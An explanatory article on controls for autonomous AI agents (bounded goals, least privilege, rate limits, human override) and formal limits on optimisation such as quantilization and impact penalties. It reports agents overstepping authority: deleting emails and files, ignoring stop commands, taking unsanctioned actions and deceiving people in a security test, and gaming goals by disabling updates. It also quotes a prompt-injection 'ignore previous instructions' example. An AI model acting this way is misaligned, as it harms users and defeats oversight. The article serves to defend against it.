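# Bounded objectives, least privilege, rate limits and human override as design requirements for autonomous AI systems

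## Autonomous agents and the four controls

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools and picks its own next step towards a goal. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent sends the email, edits the file or places the order itself, so its mistakes have often taken effect before anyone has read its output. People who build and deploy agents therefore ask for four controls: a goal with stated limits, no more access than the task needs, caps on speed and spending, and a person who can refuse, stop or reverse what the agent does. None of these controls is unique to AI, but agents put more strain on them than ordinary software does because nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance.

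### How an agent works

Definitions of "agent" vary, but they list much the same parts. The list in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is typical. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and constraints. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools are software that the agent can call to read data or to change something outside itself, for example to search the web, query a database or make a payment.

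The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request, in a fixed format, naming the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished or something else stops the cycle.

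Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to buy 20 laptops for at most $30,000 by Friday. The agent has a web browser, a company email account and a tool that places orders and charges the firm. It might start by searching for laptops at around $1,500, the average price the budget allows. It opens a few suppliers' pages, finds that one has only twelve machines in stock, emails another to ask for a bulk price, reads the reply and places an order. The manager specified none of these steps, and a different reply from the supplier would have led to different ones.

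*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that errors which are rare at any one step can compound over a long task until failure becomes likely. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the errors are independent, a fifty-step task has only about a 60% chance of finishing without an error (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). This is a rough estimate, since real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it shows why good performance on single steps is a poor predictor of performance on a whole task.

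An agent can also hand parts of its work to other agents, and some agents create these sub-agents on their own initiative. In the arrangement that IMDA calls "supervisor", one agent coordinates several specialists and calls them as if they were tools. Dividing the work this way is safer in one respect, because each specialist can have a narrower set of tools than one agent doing everything. But it also adds steps between a person's instruction and the resulting action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that operators cannot always see these delegations.

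### Action space and autonomy

IMDA separates two things that the word "powerful" tends to run together. The action space is everything an agent is able to do with the tools and access it has. Autonomy is how much the agent decides alone, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person has to agree. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
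|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the contents of folders, needs approval to read a particular file, cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem, cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and puts it into service, all without asking |

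In IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. Access to outside systems affects both, because it gives the agent more to damage and exposes it to more hostile text. A deployer can change scope and autonomy separately. The office manager could limit the purchasing agent's scope by taking away its email account, or limit its autonomy by reviewing each message before it goes out.

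Some tools make the action space hard to describe. A computer-use agent works through a screen, keyboard and browser as a person would, so it can do almost anything a person could do from the same computer.

### Three sources of harm

The problem people most commonly imagine is an agent that has the right goal but makes a mistake. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost while the inbox's contents were being condensed to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails.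 Yue told it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a similar accident, in which the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Both agents later produced messages apologising and admitting fault. Shavit and colleagues warn that a model that has to justify its behaviour after the fact is likely to make up its reasons, so an apology is almost useless as evidence of what went wrong.

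Outsiders can also cause harm through prompt injection, in which they plant text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Engineers can fix SQL injection at the root because a database can handle commands and data through separate channels. A language model, however, receives the office manager's request and a supplier's web page as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next.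 Training and filtering make attacks harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent them completely. A prudent designer therefore assumes that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do.

An agent can also cause harm by pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. The agent has done well by the measure in its instructions, without making an error or being attacked. This is usually called specification gaming. It is not obvious that more capable agents do this less, since part of being capable is finding unexpected ways to reach a target.

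These categories can be hard to separate in practice. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents acted outside the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. Some of these cases could come from misreading an instruction and others from pursuing the goal too aggressively, and an observer may not be able to tell which. The figure depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often agents overstep in an ordinary office, but it does make overstepping hard to dismiss as a freak event.

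### What each control constrains

A bounded objective limits what the agent tries to do by stating a goal with a scope, a test of completion, and limits on time, resources and side effects. "Maximise uptime" has none of these. "Keep the server available at least 99.9% of the time this month, and install every security update within a day of its release" has several, and it rules out skipping updates to avoid downtime. Bounded objectives are most effective against specification gaming but do little against prompt injection, because the planted text supplies its own goal.

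Least privilege is the rule that a program or user holds only the permissions its task requires. A permission is one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as reading a particular mailbox. A grant is the set of permissions, with any conditions, that a person or organisation gives an agent for a task. Least privilege works whatever the cause of the trouble. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them by accident, on an attacker's instructions or to free disk space. But useful tasks need dangerous permissions. An agent that buys laptops must be able to spend money, and it can spend that money badly.

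Rate limits and budgets cover some of what least privilege leaves open, by restricting how much an agent can do with the permissions it has. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time. A budget caps the total over a whole task, in money, steps, computing or items. A circuit breaker automatically halts the agent when a measured quantity crosses a threshold; Shavit and colleagues borrowed the comparison from stock exchanges, which suspend trading after a steep fall in prices. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* illustrates the need for these controls with a coding agent that allegedly deleted files at that rate. At the reported speed of more than 460 files a second, hundreds would be gone in the second or so it takes a person to read one file name.

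Human override is a person's power to refuse, pause, stop or reverse what an agent does, and it limits how long a mistake can run. Its two main forms are the approval gate and the stop mechanism. At an approval gate, the agent must wait for a person to permit a proposed action, which prevents any mistake the reviewer catches. A stop mechanism halts an agent that is already running. Yue had asked for an approval gate and, when that failed, had no working stop mechanism within reach. Shavit and colleagues add that a stop has to extend to any sub-agents, since they may keep running after the agent that gave them work is halted.

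### Limits in software and limits in the prompt

Each control can take two different forms, and many arguments about whether a control "works" depend on which form people have in mind. A prompted limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, while an enforced limit is a check at an enforcement point, where software outside the model allows or blocks a proposed action. The loop makes enforcement possible because the model only writes requests, and the software that carries them out can block them.

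The purchasing agent's $30,000 ceiling shows the difference. If the ceiling exists only in the office manager's sentence, it holds only as long as the model keeps taking it into account. It can drop out when the software condenses a long history, as the rule in Yue's inbox apparently did. An injected instruction can also override it, since both reach the model through the same channel. If the ordering tool keeps its own running total and declines any charge that would take the total past $30,000, the limit holds even when the model forgets it, misreads it or follows an attacker's text.

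IMDA accordingly advises organisations to block a forbidden tool with access controls rather than telling the agent not to use it, particularly where the stakes are high. It acknowledges that some risks are hard to address with fixed rules. Such rules work for comparing two numbers, but they cannot easily detect a misleading email to a supplier, and there a second model checking the first may be the best safeguard available. Enforced limits also cover only the routes that their designer thought to check. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent barred from an action might send an email, which it is allowed to do, persuading a person to take the action for it.

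The bounded objective is the hardest of the four controls to enforce. Software can enforce a deadline or a price limit much more easily than a requirement like "laptops suitable for the design team", which the model has to interpret. Some part of every goal exists only as an instruction in the prompt, which is a good reason not to rely on the goal alone.

### From time-sharing computers to agents

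The principle of least privilege is about fifty years old. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to the building of Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from Multics in 1974, and the following year he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial that listed eight. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as the tutorial was titled, defines least privilege as operating with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It justifies the principle mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, a reason that suits agents well. Another of the eight, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority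 may have changed since.

In the tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder also use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opening for human judgment. An approval gate for an agent is much the same idea. They distinguish protection from the mere prevention of mistakes, and write that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may be very useful for preventing mistakes but has little value as protection. This fairly describes an instruction in a prompt.

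When OpenAI published its white paper in 2023, Shavit and colleagues still thought that GPT-4, the company's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They nonetheless described most of the present controls: restrictions on the action space, approval for important actions, time-outs after which a person must reauthorise the agent, and a shutdown that the user can always trigger. They presented these as a starting point, attached long lists of open questions, and said that their practices did not cover protecting agents from hijackers. National cyber security agencies have since taken up that problem, including in guidance from Australia and its partners.

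The 1975 principles did not have to cover programs that choose their own steps. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that conventional software follows a sequence of operations fixed in code, whereas an agent chooses its sequence as it goes, and different routes to the same goal need different permissions. The purchasing agent could order the 20 laptops from a supplier the firm already uses, which takes little more than the ordering tool. It could also find a cheaper seller the firm has never used, open an account there and send the seller the company's billing details. A designer could look up the "job" Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, but the office manager's one-sentence request does not specify which of these jobs the agent has.

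## Writing a task with limits: scope, completion tests and stop conditions

The office manager can settle much of this by writing more than one sentence. A bounded task for a deployed agent has six parts: a goal, the systems and people it may involve, a test of completion, a deadline, conditions for giving up or asking, and effects the agent must not cause. The last two are easy to leave out because people writing requests are usually thinking about success.

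### The parts of a bounded task

Suppose the manager had started with the goal "keep staff equipped". That goal has no end point, and almost any purchase serves it. An agent could reasonably replace working monitors, sign a leasing contract or write to every employee asking what they would like. The table shows that goal rewritten as the laptop order.

| Part | Wording | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
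| Goal | Buy 20 laptops that meet the attached specification, for at most $30,000 | Chairs, phones, or cheap machines that cannot run the design team's software |
| Systems and people | Use the ordering tool and the purchasing mailbox; write only to suppliers on the approved list | Opening an account with an unknown seller, or surveying the staff |
| Completion | The task ends when approved suppliers have confirmed orders for all 20 machines in writing and the orders match the specification | Reporting success after merely clicking "buy" |
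| Deadline | Stop at 5 p.m. on Friday, finished or not | Searching for weeks, or buying on Monday at a price nobody has reviewed |
| Giving up or asking | If no approved supplier can meet the specification and price, stop and report; ask before accepting a substitute | Stretching the other clauses to avoid failing |
| Forbidden effects | Accept no recurring charges, cancel no existing orders, send out no staff details | A lease that looks cheap in its first month, or cancelling another team's order to free up stock |

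Without the fifth clause, an agent that finds every approved supplier sold out can only break the brief or report something false. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person by default when a situation is uncertain, and that objectives come with explicit "do-not-do" rules.

Writing the scope down changes what agents do, at least in simple cases. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did anything the user had not authorised. In one scenario, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything. The researchers also ran 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement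 of what the user had consented to. Depending on the model it used, Claude Code overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it.

These 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot, and the effect is probably smaller elsewhere. When the researchers varied the phrasing, files and distractions across a larger set, the difference for one model fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The software around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. The tests ran with permission checks disabled, so Claude Code should overstep less often when those checks are on.

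### Testing for completion

A completion test needs better evidence than the agent's own statement that it has finished. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a computer-use agent whose progress summaries separate actions it has issued, effects it has observed, and unresolved claims of completion. Issuing a command to export a file, for example, is different evidence from seeing the saved file. For the purchasing agent, the equivalents are a click on "place order", the supplier's written confirmation, and a message that the laptops are on their way.

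Even a sound completion test misses damage done along the way. The agent that destroyed the passwords passed its completion test because the rubbish was gone. Qu and colleagues therefore wrote two tests for each scenario, one to check whether the task was done and one to check whether the agent had done anything forbidden. They ran both on logs of the agent's actions and on snapshots of the files before and after.

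When the output is text, checking it usually requires a model too. IMDA describes a system from the Singapore company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires. A second model judges whether each answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved documents support it, while a separate set of numerical scores measures much the same things. The agent can revise its answer, but if no answer passes both checks within three attempts, the system ends the run. This limit is also a stop condition that the agent cannot override. The judge is the weak point because it can make some of the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

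### Fixed procedures and triggers

An organisation that already knows the right steps can require the agent to follow them. Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, stores each of its standard operating procedures as a tree of actions and decisions. A planning program follows one branch to its end before backing up to the next, and gives the model instructions for one step at a time. It also restricts which tools the model can call. If a person has to step in, the system saves its place and resumes afterwards.

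Grab reports accuracy above 99.8% in real use. Its bot for investigating hijacked accounts cut the time per case from 23 minutes to 3 and automated 87% of cases. These are the company's figures for its own product, and the work already had a written procedure, so they are weak evidence of performance on less orderly tasks.

Having a program keep track of the steps is important. *SOP-Bench* (2026) found that agents struggle to carry out complex procedures with many steps. Experts at Amazon and elsewhere helped build its more than 2,000 tasks from procedures in 12 business areas. IMDA likewise considers building a sequence into the workflow more robust than telling the agent to follow it.

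A trigger controls when the agent may start. IMDA's example is a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that reads clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents run only when a predefined workflow calls them, each has a narrow job such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and people make the decisions. With a similar trigger, the purchasing agent would start when the manager submitted a request and would not search for employees with old laptops. A trigger restricts the agent less if more people can set it off. If the agent starts whenever an email arrives, for example, anyone who has the address can start it.

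Limits can also expire when a job ends. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new signed mandate before each monthly run. It specifies which employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against the mandate.

### Checking each action against the task

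Fixed procedures don't work when nobody knows the steps in advance. An alternative is to let the agent choose its steps and check whether each one serves the user's request. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents such a check as a defence against prompt injection.

Task Shield uses a language model to extract the instructions from every message. Instructions from the user go onto a list of tasks. Other instructions can come from the agent's plan, a tool call or a tool's output, and the model scores each one from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each user task. The software adds up an instruction's scores and flags it if the total is zero. It blocks a flagged tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's tasks, so the agent can try something else. If the flagged instruction came from a tool's output, the agent receives the output with the warning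 attached.

Indirect steps can score highly. If the user wants a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores highly even though it books nothing. But a call that sends an email to Bob fails if the user wanted it sent to Alice.

The researchers tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel and messaging and plants hostile instructions in what the agent reads. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against the strongest of three attacks:

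| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 50.08% | 69.07% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.82% | 67.25% | 84.54% |
| Limiting tools to those the task needs | 6.84% | 56.28% | 72.16% |
| Task Shield | 2.07% | 69.79% | 73.20% |

This is a good result for a check that did not reduce the agent's usefulness, although 6.25% of attacks still succeeded in the banking tasks, where a successful attack could be expensive. Each task ran only once. The check is also a language model reading the same hostile text, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed to evade Task Shield might succeed.

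Even with better models, Task Shield would have a deeper limitation, because an action can serve the user's task and still be out of bounds. Disabling security updates contributes to uptime, and buying from an unapproved seller contributes to getting 20 laptops. Task Shield is built to catch goals that come from somebody else, so it helps little when the agent pursues the user's own goal badly. Some requests also require the agent to take its tasks from outside text. If a user says "complete my to-do list", the agent is supposed to follow the items on the list, and a planted item looks much like the others.

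### How written limits fail

Any written goal leaves out some of what its author wants. In the example of the agent that disables security updates, uptime is a proxy, a measurable substitute for a server that is useful and safe. Proxies work until a system optimises them hard. The laptop brief has the same weakness. If it specifies only processor and memory, an agent could satisfy it with refurbished machines that will fail within a year. The manager can add a clause about age, but other gaps will remain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing specifically for specification gaming, with security constraints scored alongside performance. The formal proposals for limiting optimisation, covered in the next section, are meant to work without a list of every gap.

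A goal can also lead an agent to cross boundaries that nobody wrote down. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

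AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the rate does not carry over to products on sale. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI also cannot yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

AISI explains that the agents pursued their goal persistently and that no instruction specifically told them not to deceive people or misuse their internet access. The task was already hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. A clause making "no permitted solution found" an acceptable answer might have helped in those runs, but it would not have been enough, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.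 AISI now plans to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it has concluded that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect it.

Written limits can disappear when the software condenses a long history into a summary, a step called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules against cheating through long programming tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and nearly two were missing by the tenth, even though the software asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51.

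In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. They attribute the difference to the model keeping what it needs to continue, which it can do without the prohibitions. An agent can also recover much of the goal from its own half-finished files, whereas "don't touch the accounts folder" may exist only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example much like Summer Yue's case, where the summary drops "Don't act until I tell you to" and the agent deletes ten emails.

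Salle and colleagues could not show that losing a rule leads an agent to break it, because the cheating in their runs began before the first summary. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Missing Boundary* by deliberately removing the limits. They gave five models simulated office and technical work in which a legitimate route to the goal always existed, but a tool for an unauthorised shortcut appeared partway through. Across ten kinds of work, agents took unauthorised action in 62% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when the limits stayed in view. In the purchasing scenario, they placed a binding order without authority in 80% of the runs with missing limits.

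The 62% rate covers only agents that had already lost their limits, and does not measure how often agents lose them. It does suggest that agents are poor at guessing a boundary they can no longer see. In an earlier part of the study, which used other kinds of work, even agents that still had their limits overstepped in 9.3% of runs where the shortcut was available. No agent overstepped when the shortcut was unavailable, whatever it remembered, which is a strong argument for removing tools the task does not need.

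Summaries seem harmless if they keep the rules. When Ying and colleagues preserved the rules in a compacted history, violations stayed at zero. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them separately from the summary. Separate storage would also help against an attack that *Governance Decay* (2026) describes, in which an outsider plants text that makes the summary more likely to omit a legitimate rule.

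Handing work from one agent to another creates a similar problem. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) used the term goal drift for an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time, and found some in every model tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, but received messages urging it to reduce emissions instead. All of them kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, with minor fluctuations.

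Then the researchers had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. The instructions had not changed, but several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions specified that it must use the whole budget, including money already invested. Clearer wording changed little for most of the others. An agent that takes over a half-finished laptop order should therefore receive the original brief and a check of the work so far, since the previous agent's history may be a bad example.

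### What a tight brief costs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the ability to accomplish underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. A tight brief limits that ability. The laptop brief prevents the agent from using a cheaper seller outside the approved list, even if the seller is honest and the manager would have welcomed the saving. If the organisation prescribes every step, the model has little left to decide, and IMDA notes that a fixed workflow without an agent may suit some uses better. For a simple order, writing the brief may also take the manager longer than placing the order.

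Stopping to ask seems to hinder task completion less than one might expect. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, while the three frameworks that overstepped more completed between 69.9% and 73.5%. The comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out, which may inflate its completion rate, and completion rates don't include the time people spend answering questions.

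Limits on effects generally restrict an agent's initiative less than limits on steps. A manager who forbids recurring charges and unapproved suppliers still leaves the agent free to compare models, negotiate a bulk discount or split the order between two suppliers. If the manager instead scripts each search and email, the agent can do these things only if the manager thought of them in advance.

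## Limiting how far a system pursues its goal: the formal proposals

No written brief covers every case, so researchers have looked for general ways to limit an agent's effort or its effects. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, and many of the tests use tiny simulated worlds.

### Why a finite task can drive unlimited effort

Even a task with an apparent end, such as buying 20 laptops, can give a maximiser reason to keep acting. A maximiser is a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Suppose a purchasing agent of this kind gets a score of 1 if 20 laptops arrive by Friday and 0 otherwise, so that its expected score is the probability of success. If one order has a 98% chance of success, a duplicate order from an independent supplier raises that to 99.96%, and a third raises it to 99.9992%. The probability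 never quite reaches 1, so the agent always finds another precaution worthwhile.

Penalizing the agent for effort solves this only for the kinds of effort the penalty covers. If each order carries a penalty of 0.01 points, the second order is still worth placing (it gains 0.0196) but the third is not (it gains about 0.0004). The agent might still send the suppliers a thousand emails, because emails carry no penalty. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that such an agent might cause "major disruptions of the broader environment" for a tiny advantage in its task. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an agent that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must have extensive control over anything that threatens it, including people.

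Today's language-model agents are not maximisers in this strict sense. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes the common belief that training a model on a reward produces a model that optimises that reward. It still argues for limiting optimisation, because a model that strongly pursues a slightly different goal is no safer. The maximiser is best read as a limiting case that real agents may approach as they get better at finding ways to raise a score.

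### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. If the threshold is a 95% chance of getting the laptops, a single order with a 98% chance of success is enough.

But an agent could also pass the threshold by ordering from ten suppliers and later cancelling nine of the orders. A threshold removes the pressure towards extreme plans without excluding them, and which acceptable plan the agent picks depends on how it searches. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the further objection that building a maximiser can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. A purchasing agent could pass its threshold by handing the order to another agent with instructions to secure the laptops by any means.

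### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilization to deal with this. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a source people already trust, such as experienced office purchasers, would take each action. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, the purchasing agent would act as those purchasers do in the best-scoring tenth of their choices. If hardly any purchaser would delegate the job to a ruthless maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

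The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add to 1, which means dividing by q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

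Now let c(a) be the cost of any harm that the score leaves out, and assume that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

If ordinary purchasing causes an average of $2 of unmeasured harm per order, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an average of at most $20. Suppose the $2 comes from one plan in 500 that does $1,000 of damage. In the worst case, all of these bad plans score in the top tenth, where they make up one plan in 50, and the expected harm is $20. A maximiser that ranked one of them highest would choose it every time and cause $1,000 of harm per order. The bound gives no protection if q is too small. At q = 0.002 it is $1,000, as much harm as the maximiser causes.

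The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption about negative costs. Suppose half of the ordinary plans do $1,004 of unmeasured harm and the other half bring $1,000 of unmeasured benefit. The average cost is again $2, but the top tenth could all be harmful plans, in which case the quantilizer would cost $1,004. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the demonstrations has a guarantee.

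Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. In the pinball game, for instance, the maximising agent could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three games by the designer's real measure. Compared with plain imitation of human players, they did substantially better in one game, but only with a very small q, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents had to approximate the right distribution from a limited number of recorded games, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that approximation.

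The safety of quantilization depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is probably safe even if nobody has checked any particular apple. It then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of past purchases would cover routine orders but offer little guidance on a supplier's bankruptcy or a forged invoice, where an agent most needs it.

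Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions can become 10^5 times as likely as under the base distribution. A harmful sequence that would occur once in a million runs under the base distribution could then occur once in ten. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would have to keep the best 63% of options at each step over five steps, or the best 95.5% over fifty, which leaves very little selection. Quantilizing once over complete plans avoids the compounding, but it requires a trusted distribution over those plans, each of which must include a response to every reply a supplier might send.

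Best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, gives a rough test of the idea. The software generates N answers and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, so the cost bound holds with N in place of 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that actual quality rises and then falls as N grows, because a wider search turns up more answers that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derived conditions under which this decline is inevitable, and found that tuning the amount of selection gave better results than standard best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead scored answers pessimistically, and its results kept improving as N grew. This is some evidence that handling doubtful answers better can achieve more than limiting search alone.

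### Impact penalties

Quantilization limits how hard an agent selects. An impact penalty instead subtracts points for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. The proposed measure, relative reachability, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the baseline and from the current state. It counts only losses of reachability and averages them over all states.

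Suppose breaking a vase makes half of all states permanently unreachable. In the simplest version the penalty is 0.5, and with β = 10 the agent loses 5 points, more than the one point it would save by taking a shortcut through the vase. If breaking eggs made as many states unreachable, the agent would still break them for an omelette worth 50 points. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too.

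The choice of baseline turns out to be surprisingly delicate. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. In another, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. In the third, a box blocks the way and the agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer path and push it somewhere recoverable. With relative reachability, in the version that also counts how long it takes to reach a state, the agents behaved as follows:

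| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Takes the sushi away so that nobody eats it | Rescues the vase | Takes the safe path |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, collects the reward, then puts it back to break | Takes the safe path |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase | Takes the safe path |

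The vase result is an example of offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can stop the penalty by undoing its rescue. A purchasing agent with the same baseline might order the laptops, collect its reward and cancel the order. Measuring only the effect of the latest action removes this incentive because the agent is penalized for each change only once.

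Even that baseline can miss side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. Delayed effects are also hard to measure, since putting a vase on the belt does no damage until some steps later. The method therefore has to simulate what would happen afterwards if the agent acted and if it did nothing.

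Turner and colleagues generalised the measure in attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals besides its real one and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If Qi(s, a) is the most reward it could still earn on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, the penalty is the sum over all the extra goals of

|Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, do nothing)|

The method divides this sum by the total the agent could earn on the extra goals by doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses, so acquiring new powers also lowers the agent's reward. The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in the box-pushing test, presumably because a box stuck in a corner interferes with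 many goals at once.

Turner and colleagues tested their full method in five gridworlds. In four, it reached its goal without causing the side effect. In the fifth, reaching the goal required disabling an off switch, and the method left the switch alone. An ordinary learning agent passed two of the five tests, and the original form of relative reachability passed three. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the details of the penalty seem to matter more than the choice between the two measures.

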